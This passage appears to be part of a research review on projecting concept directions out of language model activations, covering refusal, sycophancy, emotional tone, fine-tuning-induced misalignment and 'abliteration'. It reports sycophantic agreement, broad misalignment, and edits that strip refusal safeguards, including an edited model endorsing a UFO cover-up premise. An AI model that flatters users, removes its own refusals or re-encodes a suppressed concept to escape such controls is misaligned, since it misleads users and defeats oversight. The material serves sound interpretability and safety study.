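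Three models are weak evidence for such a rule. The interval for Qwen2.5-1.5B includes −4.8, the effect in Qwen2.5-7B, so the smaller model may have responded just as strongly. Qwen2.5-1.5B was also the negative control, but projecting out a random direction in Qwen2.5-7B would have been a more direct test. The null result in Llama-3.1-8B is better supported, because its interval excludes an effect as large as Qwen2.5-7B's. However, the software that ran the hooks made Llama-3.1-8B repeat itself in 13% of conversations, with or without the projection.

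In the new experiments, Aamir and Bin Adil also tested every attention head in all eight models to check whether the earlier search had covered the wrong part of the model. Heads that predicted giving in were most common in the models that already had a good direction in the residual stream, so the heads did not contain a signal that the residual stream lacked.

### Sycophancy along and outside its direction

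For sycophancy more broadly, Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu measured how much of the behaviour one direction accounts for. They ran a Qwen model on the same 64 questions with an instruction to be sycophantic and with an instruction not to be. Each question came with a sycophantic answer and a normal one, and they measured the model's preference as the sycophantic answer's average log-probability per token minus the normal answer's. The preference was 0.25 under the sycophantic instruction and −0.15 under the other, a gap of 0.40.

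They then edited the sycophantic run at layer 20, replacing parts of each hidden state in the answer with the corresponding parts from the other run:

- Replacing only the component along the sycophancy direction closed 30% of the gap.
- Replacing everything except that component closed 49%.
- Replacing the whole hidden state closed 81%.

A single direction that accounts for 30% of the difference is important in a space of thousands of dimensions, but most of the difference lies outside it. Replacing the whole state still left a fifth of the gap, probably because the instruction's tokens were untouched and later layers could still attend to them. The edit differed slightly from a projection because it set the component to its value in a normal answer instead of to zero, which avoids the problem of an unusual zero point. The effect was measured as a preference between prepared answers, so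 it could be different in freely written text.

Projecting out a direction can also increase the behaviour it is named for. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, derived a "sycophancy" direction by comparing prompts in which the user held a wrong opinion with prompts in which the user was right. Projecting it out raised the rate of sycophantic agreement from 10.5% to 100% in Gemma-2-27B and by 27 percentage points in Llama-3.3-70B.

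Pandey's explanation is that the direction carries a signal that the user's statement is wrong, which the model needs in order to disagree. The contrast between wrong and right opinions supports this, since the prompts differ in whether the opinion is true, not in whether the model agrees. So does a second experiment, in which Pandey switched off a small set of attention heads in Gemma-2-2B that carried the signal both when a user asserted something and when the model judged an isolated statement. Sycophancy rose from 28% to 81%, while accuracy at judging statements barely changed, from 69% to 70%. Switching off random heads with equally large outputs had less effect. Anyone using projection to reduce sycophancy therefore has to check whether it rises or falls, even when the direction separates the examples perfectly.

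### Emotional tone

Projection barely changed emotional tone when Dang and Ngo applied their refusal procedure, unchanged, to four emotions (happy, sad, angry and afraid). The directions they found looked sensible. The happy direction, for example, mainly changed the token scores of words such as "joyful" and "delighted". But projecting the directions out at full strength changed a judge's rating of the emotion by an average of only 2.9 points across 36 combinations of model, emotion and method.

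Stronger edits mainly changed the vocabulary. At three times full strength, projecting out the centred direction removed 60% of the emotion's words but lowered the judged emotion by only 19 points, evidently because a story can convey an emotion without naming it. The same edit also substantially changed 53–62% of answers to unrelated prompts. The anger direction mostly affected closing quotation marks, apparently because angry characters shout in dialogue. Removing it moved the anger from the dialogue into the narration.

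All of these edits came after the last layer, too late to affect most of the computation, so the experiment doesn't show whether projection in the middle layers would have more effect on tone.

### Projection during training and at generation time

Nadaf's persona subspace can be used to compare removing a concept while a model learns a behaviour with removing it afterwards. Fine-tuning on bad advice in a narrow domain had made a Qwen model misbehave on unrelated questions. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. Nadaf counted an answer as broadly misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and, to exclude gibberish, at least 50 for coherence.

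| When Nadaf applied the projection | Effect of removing the persona subspace | Effect of removing a random subspace |
|---|---|---|
| During fine-tuning | Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0% | Misaligned answers stayed at 27.5% |
| At generation time, after fine-tuning | Removed 36.0% of the misalignment | Slightly increased it (by 1.6%) |

The 36.0% figure is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 16.6% to 51.9%, but removal during training clearly worked better. Coherence also rose from 85.9 to 96.3, so the model had not merely become too incoherent to count as misaligned.

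However, the projection also removed the narrow behaviour that the fine-tuning was supposed to teach. The model's score for following the bad advice it had trained on fell from 0.902 to 0.000, though Nadaf had required in advance that it fall by no more than 5 percentage points. Giving reckless advice in one field may be part of a general tendency to give reckless advice, in which case no projection could remove the general tendency and keep the narrow behaviour. The score for the narrow behaviour also came from the same alignment ratings as the main result, so anything that improved those ratings everywhere would have lowered it automatically. For both reasons, the experiment doesn't show that projection can let a model learn a narrow behaviour while preventing the training from changing its behaviour more broadly.

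Nadaf considered another explanation, that the projection had damaged the model's general character as an assistant. The persona subspace overlapped substantially with a known "assistant" direction (average cosine 0.565). When Nadaf removed that overlap from the subspace before the projection, the rate of misaligned answers was still 0.0%.

The weaker effect at generation time has at least two possible causes. Fine-tuning may have given the model several ways to produce the behaviour, only some of which use the subspace. Or the edit may have been too weak, since Nadaf worked with the subspace at three of the model's 48 layers and the other layers could add back some of the removed component. Nadaf's measurements cannot separate these explanations. Adding the subspace had a larger effect than removing it. When Nadaf added it to the original model, which had not been trained on the bad advice,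 up to 45.4% of the answers were misaligned.

The effect also depends on where the projection acts during training. When Nadaf projected the same subspace out of the weight updates instead of the hidden states, the model became about as misaligned as it did without any intervention (26.6% against 26.7%). Three attempts to remove the behaviour by editing the weights after training also failed.

Subtracting a fixed amount of the direction during training can backfire. Nadaf cites an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt (2026) in which steering a smaller model away from the persona direction during fine-tuning raised broad misalignment from 24% to 51%. Their explanation is that subtraction pushes the component below zero and training then changes the weights to raise it again. Projection keeps the component at zero whatever the weights write along the direction, so changing what they write there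 would not lower the training loss. The experiment had only one run per condition, and its training data and method differed from Nadaf's.

### How training can restore a removed concept

A network that keeps training under a projection can learn to store the concept elsewhere. *Shaping & Monitoring* works this out for a very small linear network. An encoder turns the input x into z = Wx, a fixed projection P removes the direction that holds an unwanted feature u, and an output vector w reads the answer from what is left:

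ŷ = w · (PWx)

Let W_u be the column of W that encodes u. Gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error, changes this column in proportion to

−(average of error × u) × Pw

The formula has two factors, an average and the vector Pw. The average measures whether the network's errors are correlated with u. It is nonzero if u helps to predict the answer, because removing u then creates such a correlation. Pw is the direction along which the output depends on what the projection leaves. The network therefore starts to encode u along a direction that the output already uses, from the first training step. The old encoding along the removed direction receives no further updates. In the researchers' simulation, the correlation between u and what reached the output rose from 0.02 to 0.61.

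The natural countermeasure is to find the direction again from time to time and project out the new one. The researchers tried this in a small network with nonlinear layers, and the result depended on how often they did it:

- With 20 or more training steps between updates, the network rebuilt a linear encoding each time. Linear probes could explain at least 90% of the variation in u. A fresh projection then cut accuracy to about 0.50, below the 0.652 that was possible without using u at all. The new encoding had shared its direction with legitimate features, so removing it damaged them too.
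- With 10 or fewer steps between updates, linear probes found almost nothing, but a nonlinear probe explained 99% of the variation. A fresh projection left accuracy at 0.80, almost the best possible when using u (0.806).

In the second case, the network had learned to store u as a product with another feature, like the hidden state (c, yc) above, and the next layer had learned to decode it. When the researchers removed that layer, leaving only a linear output, accuracy fell to 0.50, so the stored feature was useful only because a nonlinear layer followed it. These results come from a single run of a toy network, but the results on bird photographs suggest that larger networks can also store a concept in nonlinear form.

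The toy model seems to predict that fine-tuning would give Nadaf's network a new encoding that survives the projection, but it didn't. The narrow behaviour had not come back either, so there was no sign of such an encoding. The fine-tuning may have been too short, or the small set of weights it adjusted may have been unable to build one.

Projection at generation time avoids this problem because the weights are fixed, so the model cannot learn a new encoding. However, the projection may still miss alternative encodings and routes that the model acquired during its original training.

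### Compact and diffuse behaviours

Projection removes anywhere from most of a behaviour, as with refusal and clarification requests, to almost none of it, as with emotional tone. Dang and Ngo argue that this is partly because a few early tokens determine whether the model refuses, whereas emotional tone is spread over the whole text.

Projecting out the centred direction changed the most likely next token in 70–97% of refusal examples and 5–15% of emotion examples. An engineer can run this check in advance without generating any text, at least for edits after the last layer.

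Timing cannot be the whole explanation, because a model that gives in to an objection also does so within a few tokens, since the answer to a trivia question is short, yet projection removed at most a quarter of the switches. For projection to work, the behaviour must also depend mostly on the component it removes. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu compared refusal and sycophancy within one model. After they disabled the connections that produce the refusal component, restoring that component alone brought back 94% of the lost refusal signal. For sycophancy, the replacement experiment showed that the corresponding component accounted for less than a third.

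The two behaviours also differed in how much of the network contributes to the component. For refusal, 699 of about 261,000 candidate connections were enough to reconstruct the component. The sycophancy component, measured on the prompt at the same layer, needed 16,451. The researchers caution that the counts are not strictly comparable, because they disturbed the two components in different ways before reconstructing them. But a component with many sources is probably harder to suppress, because deleting it at one point leaves most of those sources able to write it again.

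Some behaviours may also look diffuse because one name covers several behaviours. "Sycophancy" can mean accepting a false claim, abandoning a correct answer or praising poor work, and the model may handle each separately. If so, a single direction captures part of one or a blend of several. Narrower definitions might make each behaviour easier to remove, but the results for yielding show that they don't guarantee a good direction.

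The studies differ in their models, layers and measures, so their percentages don't reliably rank the behaviours. Dang and Ngo come closest to a fair comparison because they applied one procedure to both refusal and emotion. Repeating it in the middle layers would show whether emotional tone resists projection or they edited too late in the model.

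## Effects on knowledge, fluency and ordinary answers

Projection is thought to leave a model's other abilities intact, mainly because of benchmark scores that Arditi and colleagues published in 2024. They removed the refusal direction from 13 chat models by editing the weights, which is equivalent to projecting it out at every layer, and ran standard tests before and after. MMLU contains multiple-choice exam questions in dozens of subjects, and ARC contains multiple-choice science questions from school tests. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems for which the model writes out a solution. TruthfulQA contains questions that some people would answer with a popular misconception. The table shows the change in score, in percentage points, for the largest model of each family.

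| Model | MMLU | ARC | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | +0.1 | +0.2 | −0.7 | −2.4 |
| Yi 34B | −1.4 | +0.7 | +0.5 | −3.5 |
| Llama-2 70B | +0.1 | −0.2 | +1.5 | −1.0 |
| Llama-3 70B | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.4 | −2.3 |
| Qwen 72B | −0.7 | −0.4 | +0.8 | −1.4 |

On tests other than TruthfulQA, only two of the 13 models scored outside the 99% confidence intervals of the originals. Yi 34B lost 1.4 points on MMLU and 1.3 on WinoGrande, a test of which noun a pronoun refers to. Qwen 7B lost 2.0 points on MMLU and 6.3 on GSM8K, the largest change on any test. The other three Qwen models lost at most 1.0 point on GSM8K, so the problem doesn't seem to affect the whole family.

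TruthfulQA scores fell in all 13 models, by 1.0 to 5.9 points. Arditi and colleagues suggest that the test's questions are close to the kind models refuse, since its categories include misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies. When asked why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships, Llama-3 8B originally objected to the premise, but after the edit it offered reasons for a cover-up, such as fear of panic. Fine-tuning a model to stop refusing also lowers its TruthfulQA score, so the loss probably comes from weakening refusal rather than from projection itself. It is still a side effect, because the edit weakened the correction of false premises as well as the refusal of dangerous requests, and these are different things to a user.

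Arditi and colleagues also measured how well the edited models predicted text, using cross-entropy loss. This is the average of −log(probability) over the tokens that came next, so lower is better. On answers that each original model had written to harmless instructions, projection raised the loss by 0.003 to 0.068. Additive steering, which subtracts the difference in means at one layer, raised it by 0.102 to 0.599, at least six times as much in every model. They attribute this to subtraction pushing harmless hidden states, which already had little of the component, far from their usual values.

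These results depend partly on how the researchers chose the direction. They computed many candidates and discarded any whose removal changed the next-token probabilities on harmless prompts by a KL divergence (a measure of the difference between two probability distributions) of 0.1 or more. Without this check, removing a direction might lower benchmark scores more.

### Stable scores and rewritten answers

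In November 2026, Dang and Ngo ran similar tests on eight newer models, again removing refusal directions but only after the last layer. MMLU scores changed by at most 0.7 points. Dang and Ngo also had each model answer 100 harmless prompts with and without the projection, and compared the two texts using a standard similarity score, which is twice the number of characters that match in the same order, divided by the combined length. For example, two 400-character answers with 150 matching characters would score 300/800, or 0.375. They counted an answer as rewritten if it scored below 0.5.

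| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Harmless answers rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 43.5% | 42.8% | 59.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 67.9% | 68.0% | 30.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.5% | 71.4% | 35.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 61.1% | 60.9% | 67.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 56.4% | 57.1% | 87.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64.0% | 64.0% | 45.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 56.5% | 55.8% | 44.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.8% | 69.4% | 73.2% |

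With the direction projected out, Gemma-2-2B scored 0.7 points higher on MMLU, but seven eighths of its ordinary answers changed substantially. Removing the common mode from the direction lowered the share of changed answers by 12 to 40 percentage points in the four models where the direction and the common mode overlapped most. Depending on the model, 26% to 71% of answers still changed substantially.

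The two studies are not directly comparable because the 2024 edit acted at every layer and used directions that had passed the check on harmless prompts, while the 2026 edit acted at one point and had no such check. The 2024 edit might have produced higher or lower rewriting rates than the 2026 edit did. Even so, the 2026 rates show that a stable MMLU score is not evidence that a model's ordinary answers have stayed the same.

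### Why multiple-choice tests miss the change

Dang and Ngo scored each MMLU question by taking the highest-scoring of four tokens, A, B, C and D, as the model's answer. A projection after the last layer shifts each token's score by an amount fixed for that token, multiplied by a factor that depends on the input. If it lowers the scores of all four letters by about 2, a model that scored A at 6 and B at 4 still answers A. In free text, the letters compete with the whole vocabulary, so the same shift could make "Here" or "The" score higher than the word that would have opened the answer. MMLU scores would not reflect this change.

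Free text also gives the edit more chances to change the output, because the model chooses a new token at every step. Dang and Ngo let the models write up to 256 tokens. If the projection had a 1% chance of changing the preferred token at each step, the chance of at least one change in 256 steps would be 1 − 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 92%. Once one word differs, the model continues from the new word, so the texts can diverge further even if the projection has no further effect. In Qwen2.5-3B, for example, the predicted first token changed on only 8.1% of harmless prompts, but 67.5% of the answers were rewritten.

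The same arithmetic explains how projection could cause a lot of rewriting even though the loss increases in 2024 were small. Projection raised the loss of Llama-3 70B on its own answers by 0.010 per token. Over 256 tokens this adds up to 2.56, which makes the original answer as a whole about 13 times less likely.

A stable MMLU score is weaker evidence that an edit preserves knowledge when the edit comes after the last layer, because that is too late to disturb the retrieval of knowledge. The 2024 scores are better evidence because that edit was applied throughout the network.

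Mathematics problems with written solutions are a harder test. Dang and Ngo gave three models 100 GSM8K problems each. Qwen2.5-7B solved 90% in every condition, Llama-3.1-8B fell from 82% to between 79% and 81%, and Gemma-2-9B fell from 84% to 83%. The models could evidently still reason correctly in text, but 100 problems are too few to rule out a loss of a few percentage points.

### Whether the rewritten answers are worse

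Dang and Ngo used Qwen3-8B to judge which of two answers to a harmless prompt was more helpful, accurate and complete. Language models often favour the first answer they are shown, so Dang and Ngo presented each pair in both orders and counted a tie unless the same answer won both times. Under plain projection, wins and losses differed by at most 10 points in all eight models, and the centred edit did about as well. The affine edit, which sets the component to its ordinary average, was clearly worse in Gemma-2-9B, where the edited answer lost 28% of comparisons and won 4.5%.

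Most rewrites were harmless in this sense because an ordinary request has many good answers. A model asked for three benefits of exercise can pick different ones or list them in another order. In Gemma-2-2B, the plain edit rewrote 87.5% of the answers, but at least 78% of pairs were ties, so most of the rewritten answers must have tied with the originals.

However, a weak judge that prefers the first answer would also produce ties, and Qwen3-8B is a fairly small model. A 10-point difference can also be more serious than it sounds. In Llama-3.1-8B, where plain projection had the worst result, 81–83% of pairs were ties, so the judge must have preferred the original in about 14% of pairs and the edited answer in about 4%, a ratio of more than three to one. The judge's question also leaves out changes in tone or attitude, which can matter even when an answer is equally helpful.

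The rewriting rates need a baseline, because almost any disturbance can change the wording of a long answer. In Jalal-Kamali's experiment, projecting out the direction for clarification requests changed the wording of all 100 responses, but projecting out a random direction also changed 86. Dang and Ngo report no such control for their rewriting rates. Their measure is stricter, since a few changed words would not bring the similarity below 0.5. Even so, some of the rewriting probably reflects how easily a model's text diverges rather than what the refusal direction contains. They acknowledge that the rate depends on how much each model's own text varies.

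### Collapse and the judges that score it

Some edited models stop producing usable text. Dang and Ngo detected this with file compression, which shortens text by storing repeated passages only once. Normal prose about as long as the models' outputs shrinks to 40–60% of its original size. They counted an output as collapsed if it was at least 200 bytes long and shrank to less than 20%.

By this test, Gemma-2-9B collapsed on half of the 240 prompts under plain projection, with outputs such as "Here's the truth: Here Here Here". The prompts were harmful requests, on which the refusal component is large, so this is not a collapse rate for ordinary use. No other model exceeded 4.2% in any run, and a random direction caused no collapse in the three models where Dang and Ngo tried one. In Gemma-2-9B, the rate rose with the strength of the edit, from 1% at half strength to 83% at 1.25 times full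 strength. Using the centred direction reduced the rate at full strength to 1%.

The compression test detects only repetition. The string of digits and word fragments that Marshall and colleagues got from a recurrent network would probably pass it, because such text contains little repetition. Catching such failures requires a fluency rating or a reader.

Collapsed text can also make measurements of the target behaviour unreliable. Dang and Ngo ran two standard harmfulness classifiers on the same 120 collapsed outputs. The HarmBench classifier labelled 2 of them harmful, while Llama Guard 3 labelled 118 harmful. The two agreed on 120 fluent outputs from the same model. The HarmBench classifier's instructions require an unambiguous example of the harmful behaviour, which a repeated word does not provide. Llama Guard processes the request together with the answer, so the request may have caused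 its harmful labels.

Llama Guard alone showed a 46-point difference between the plain and centred edits in Gemma-2-9B, but the difference was no longer significant once Dang and Ngo counted collapsed outputs as failures. The same error can occur when the behaviour being removed is harmless. If a judge checks only whether a reply agrees with a user's mistake, a reply of "Here Here Here" does not agree, so a projection that makes the model incoherent would appear to have removed its sycophancy. Nadaf's minimum coherence score guards against the reverse error, in which gibberish is counted as bad behaviour, but researchers who use such a rule still have to report the share of incoherent answers it excludes.

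### Comparison with other ways of steering

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) makes the broadest recent comparison of side effects. It uses SteerScope, a test suite from October 2026, to compare 23 methods on two Gemma-2 models. Four of the methods are prompting or fine-tuning. The other 19 edit hidden states, but none of those 19 is plain projection. Most add a vector, and some rotate the hidden state. The closest to projection is LoReFT, which edits the component in a learned subspace but trains the edit to produce a desired output instead of setting the component to zero.

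The suite also tests the opposite task, in which each method tries to bring a given concept into the model's answers and a judge rates the result from 0 to 2. Eleven further measures cover side effects, including fluency, relevance to the question, MMLU, mathematics, following precise instructions, social bias, TruthfulQA and refusing harmless requests. Yang and colleagues convert the change in each measure to a fraction of its range and average the fractions, so a composite of 0.10 means the measures worsened by an average of a tenth of their range.

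Every method that edits hidden states and expressed the concept more strongly than a good prompt also caused more side effects. One learned additive method, A-PSR, raised the concept rating in the 9-billion-parameter model by 1.30 points, with a composite side-effect score of 0.12. The result hardly depends on the weights given to the eleven measures. Prompting kept its position in over 99.8% of draws with random weights, and in 89% and 92% of draws for the two models when the weights fell mostly on a few measures.

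This ranking doesn't carry over to projection. Forcing an unrelated concept into an answer almost inevitably makes the answer less relevant, so the suite counts part of the intended effect as damage. Removing a behaviour doesn't inherently reduce relevance. Studies of projection should still include prompting as a comparison. If an instruction to correct users' mistakes reduces sycophancy as much as deleting a direction does, with fewer changes elsewhere, there is little reason to edit the hidden states.

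Yang and colleagues also tested the steered models in languages other than English. In the smaller model, the concept usually appeared about as strongly in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish as in English. However, relevance fell more in these languages for 11 of 13 methods, and fluency for 9 of 13. For additive steering with a difference in means, the loss of fluency rose from 0.26 to 0.58 on the two-point scale. It is an open question whether projection also does more damage outside the language of its examples, but English-only tests could not reveal it.

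Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, examined how well good scores on one set of tests predict scores on others, again using only additive steering. For seven behaviours in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, Raj chose the strongest edit that kept losses on MMLU, ARC and HellaSwag (a test of choosing the most plausible continuation) within 3 points, allowing for sampling error. On new questions from the same three tests, 44 of the 55 chosen edits still met the limit. Results were worse on tests that were not used to choose the edits. GSM8K accuracy fell by 10.24 points on average, and perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose by 6.63%.

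The GSM8K figure is imprecise, because each model answered only 64 questions and the loss was statistically clear in just 14 of 56 conditions. Still, it is consistent with the idea that long written solutions can reveal damage that single-letter answers don't. Raj also found that some steered versions of Llama 3.1 never finished their answers, even with 4,096 tokens available, which a multiple-choice test cannot detect because it stops at the first token.

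### What a sound evaluation reports

Before measuring side effects, researchers have to check that the edit did what they intended. *The Pain Axis* (2026), a study of a direction for expressions of distress, measured the component along the removed direction at every layer while the model wrote, to confirm that it was gone. The study's models expressed no distress on neutral prompts even before the edit, so their unchanged answers to those prompts could not show whether the direction mattered. A test for side effects likewise needs prompts on which the model shows the relevant ability or behaviour before the edit.

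The edited and unedited runs should differ only in the projection. Aamir and Bin Adil generated both with the same software, since small numerical differences between programs can change an answer by themselves. In their study of pushback, the projection also changed the model's first answers, so they compared only questions that the model had answered correctly in both runs. Otherwise, the model might have switched answers less often just because the mix of questions was different. They calculated confidence intervals by resampling whole questions, because conversations about the same question are not independent.

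Dang and Ngo recommend reporting the target behaviour among fluent outputs, the collapse rate, and a comparison of free-form answers. The collapse rate is needed because an edit can look effective when judged only on the few outputs that remain fluent. The comparison of answers should include a random-direction control, preferably one that disturbs unrelated text as much as the real edit does. Raj matched random additive edits in this way and found that they had almost no effect on the target behaviours. Reports should also give a quality rating alongside the rewriting rate, with wins and losses listed separately, because many wins and losses can cancel out to a net figure near zero.

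An evaluation of side effects should include at least one task that requires a long written answer and at least one test that the researchers didn't use to choose the direction, layer or strength. It should also include tasks close to the targeted behavior, as TruthfulQA is to refusal. For a sycophancy direction, these would be questions on which the user is right, to check that the model still agrees when it should.

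## Effects on optimism, confidence and other dispositions

A model's dispositions, such as optimism and stated confidence, can change while its test scores stay about the same. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) measured such dispositions by having models bet on whether stocks would rise or fall. "Abliteration" is a popular name for deleting a model's refusal direction from its weights, which is equivalent to projecting that direction out at every layer. Weekly stock movements are nearly as unpredictable as a coin toss, so a consistent difference between two models' bets reflects disposition rather than skill.

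### Bets on Warsaw stocks

Fafuła runs a simulated fund for the Warsaw Stock Exchange in which language models play the staff. Four analysts write briefs, eight experts argue in pairs for and against a stock, and a research director bets on whether its price will rise or fall. Fafuła saved the briefs and debates and replayed only the director's decision, so every model received the same text.

Along with the bet, the director had to choose a horizon of one, two or four weeks, list the main risks, and state a confidence between 0 and 1. It also had to write a "confession", one true sentence that counted against its decision.

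The study covered 60 stocks over 18 weeks, from March to July 2026. It tested four models: Google's Gemma-4-26B, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B, and a version of each with its refusal direction removed. The same publisher made both edited versions. Each model made five decisions per stock per week, or 5,400 in all, for a total of 21,600 across the four models.

Neither original model refused the task in any of its 5,400 decisions, so the edit had no refusals to remove here. Any difference between an edited model and its original is therefore a side effect. The table shows these differences (edited minus original), with 95% intervals in brackets.

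| Measure | Gemma | Qwen | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upward bets, percentage points | +12.2 (8.5 to 16.0) | +7.4 (5.0 to 9.7) | Preregistered |
| Length of the confession, words | +4.0 (3.8 to 4.2) | +7.4 (7.1 to 7.7) | Exploratory |
| Words of doubt per 100 words of confession | −0.95 (−1.11 to −0.80) | −2.17 (−2.25 to −2.09) | Exploratory |
| Concessive words per 100 words of confession | +1.39 (1.31 to 1.48) | +1.00 (0.88 to 1.12) | Exploratory |
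| Average stated confidence | −0.008 (−0.010 to −0.006) | +0.109 (0.097 to 0.120) | Exploratory |
| One-week horizons, percentage points | −0.24 (−0.54 to −0.02) | −42.0 (−46.5 to −37.5) | Exploratory |

Both edited models bet on a rise more often than the originals and justified their choices at greater length. They used fewer words such as "risk" and "uncertainty" and more concessions such as "although" and "despite". Confidence rose in one model and fell in the other. The original Qwen chose the one-week horizon about 95% of the time and the edited version about 55%, while both Gemma models nearly always chose one week.

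The index of large companies gained 15.4% over the period, but the shift towards upward bets doesn't depend on a rising market. Both versions of each model bet on the same market, and the gap between them appeared both in weeks when the index fell (9.0 points for Gemma and 10.3 for Qwen) and in weeks when it rose (13.8 and 5.9). The gap was also similar for large and mid-sized companies.

The extra optimism didn't make the models better at investing. For large companies, the edited Gemma's bets gained an average of 0.57% in rising weeks and lost an average of 0.61% in falling weeks, while the original model's bets returned close to zero in both. A model that bets on a rise more often will appear more skilled as long as the market goes up.

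### What Fafuła predicted in advance

Before collecting the data, Fafuła registered predictions that the edited models would bet on a rise more often, state very low confidence less often, and express less doubt in their confessions. Only the first counts as confirmed.

The second prediction failed because at most 0.2% of any model's decisions fell below 0.45, the registered threshold for low confidence. With a threshold of 0.60, which Fafuła chose after seeing the data, Gemma's share of low-confidence decisions rose from 16% to 30%, the opposite of the prediction.

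The result matched the third prediction, but Fafuła settled on the list of doubt words only after the run, despite having promised to do so beforehand. The choice matters because, if concessions count as doubt, the edited Gemma used 0.43 more doubt words per 100 words than the original Gemma, while the edited Qwen used 1.17 fewer than the original Qwen.

Longer confessions could also explain part of the drop, because the score is a rate per 100 words. If Gemma's original confessions averaged 11 or 12 words, four extra words that express no doubt would produce the whole decline. For added length to explain Qwen's whole decline, its original confessions would have to average between four and five words, which is too short for a sentence that argues against a decision. The evidence that doubt itself decreased is therefore more convincing for Qwen.

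### Whether the edited models merely speak more freely

Fafuła gives two arguments against the idea that the edit let the models state views they used to hold back. First, the original models never refused the task, so no refusal was hiding an opinion. Second, if the edit had only made the models speak more freely, both families should have sounded more confident, but Gemma's stated confidence fell.

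The argument from refusals is a good one against the idea of suppressed answers, but it doesn't rule out a milder explanation. A direction that separates refused prompts from accepted ones may also encode a general wariness, which could make a model hedge and predict bad outcomes without refusing. Removing that wariness would produce more upward bets and fewer words of doubt, as observed in both model families.

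The argument from confidence is weaker than it looks, because Gemma's average confidence fell by less than 0.01. That would happen if confidence dropped from, for example, 0.65 to 0.60 in about one decision in seven. I would put more weight on the fact that the same kind of edit raised Qwen's confidence by 0.109 but hardly changed Gemma's. Even if lost wariness explains the optimism, the change would still be a side effect, since someone who removes refusals hasn't asked for a model that invests more optimistically.

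General damage is also a poor explanation, at least for Qwen. Both Qwen versions followed the output format every time, listed four risks on average, and always named a concrete event or price that would reverse the bet. But Gemma named one 95% of the time before the edit and 85% after.

Stated confidence was a poor guide to how consistent a model's decisions were. In all four models, the five decisions on the same stock and week agreed 91–95% of the time. The edited Gemma's stated confidence was slightly lower than the original's, but its bets changed no more often.

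### How far the result generalises

The narrow intervals can give a false sense of certainty because Fafuła calculated them by resampling the 18 weeks. They describe how much the result would vary with other weeks, not with other edits or models. The study has only one edit per family, and if such edits raised or lowered optimism at random, both edits would raise it a quarter of the time. A random-direction control would help test this possibility, but the study has none. The study is strong evidence that these two edited models differ from their originals, but much weaker evidence that removing refusal generally makes models optimistic.

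Using one publisher makes it less likely that a difference in method explains the difference between Gemma and Qwen. But it also means that the optimism could come from something peculiar to that publisher's procedure, which is not fully public. The edit is equivalent to runtime projection only if it removes the same direction from everything that writes to the residual stream and changes nothing else.

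The forum post *I bet abliteration's cost was sloppy implementation* offers some indirect evidence on this. According to the post, the publisher uses a simple script that takes the direction from a fixed layer without checking how removing it affects harmless prompts. The post started from the prediction that this lack of screening would explain about three quarters of another edited Qwen model's loss on TruthfulQA. But a version made with a properly screened direction lost nearly as much (6.16 points against 7.02), so crude selection seems to explain little of that loss. This is only one model and one benchmark, though, and TruthfulQA is more closely related to refusal than most benchmarks are, so a screened direction might still leave the stock bets unchanged.

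The task is also narrow, since the models played one role, in Polish, at one sampling setting. Fafuła notes that the shift might be general positivity or agreeableness, unrelated to finance. Testing similar choices in other fields, such as whether a project will finish on time, could show whether the shift is specific to finance.

### Artefacts in edited checkpoints

Fafuła's project also produced two false leads, both caused by differences in the files and software around the models. Anyone who compares a downloaded edited checkpoint (a saved set of weights) with its original could be misled in the same way.

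The first came from quantisation, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits to save memory. In a pilot study, Fafuła compared an original model with an edited one, each compressed to four bits by a different program. The edit seemed to have eliminated low-confidence decisions. With uncompressed weights, it instead lowered Gemma's stated confidence. The pilot's decisions were also very unstable: with five samples per case, the bets disagreed in 45% of cases, compared with 5–9% in the main study. Fafuła attributes much of this instability to a more complex prompt and to noise from the compression.

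The other artefact came from the chat template, the file that turns a conversation into the exact text a model receives. The edited Gemma came with an older template, which wrapped the instructions in brackets and printed codes in place of line breaks, so the two Gemma models received different prompts. Fafuła discarded all the edited model's decisions and collected them again with the original template. The edited Qwen also had a different template, but it produced identical text for this task.

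Neither problem would produce an error message. Fafuła found the faulty template by checking the text each model received, token by token, against the logged token counts, and also compared the weights, settings and vocabulary files of each pair. Fafuła concludes that such artefacts are the norm in studies of community checkpoints. Two cases in one project are weak evidence for that general claim, but they justify checking for such artefacts.

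Runtime projection avoids most of this, because the edited and unedited runs use the same checkpoint and template. Repeating the stock bets with runtime projection, and with a random direction as a control, would answer several of the objections above.

### The earlier impression of an unchanged personality

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues wrote that preliminary experiments on Llama-3 8B suggested no change in a model's "chat personality" or in its behaviour outside refusal. On harmless prompts, they found the answers of the edited and original models practically indistinguishable, and often identical. Their three printed examples were a summary of a successful small business, a list of Mexican foods, and an explanation of two kinds of software.

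This doesn't contradict Fafuła's result. None of the three prompts requires a judgement about an uncertain future, so the answers couldn't show a shift in optimism. Reading only a few answers can also easily miss a change. If an edit changed 12% of a model's choices, three examples would show no change about 68% of the time (0.88³). Fafuła could detect the shift only because the models made the same kind of choice thousands of times.

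In one of the 2024 examples, Arditi and colleagues asked the edited model which of five requests it should reject. It picked the same three as the original model, so its description of its own behaviour had not changed even though the behaviour had. But its reasons no longer made sense. It said it should reject one dangerous request because it was a factual question and not a creative one.

### How steering one behaviour affects 66 others

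Fafuła measured a handful of dispositions after a single kind of edit. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (August 2026), Ong, Sim and colleagues measured how steering each of 67 behaviours changes all the others. They used additive steering, not projection. The behaviours include giving examples, showing empathy, admitting uncertainty and asking clarifying questions.

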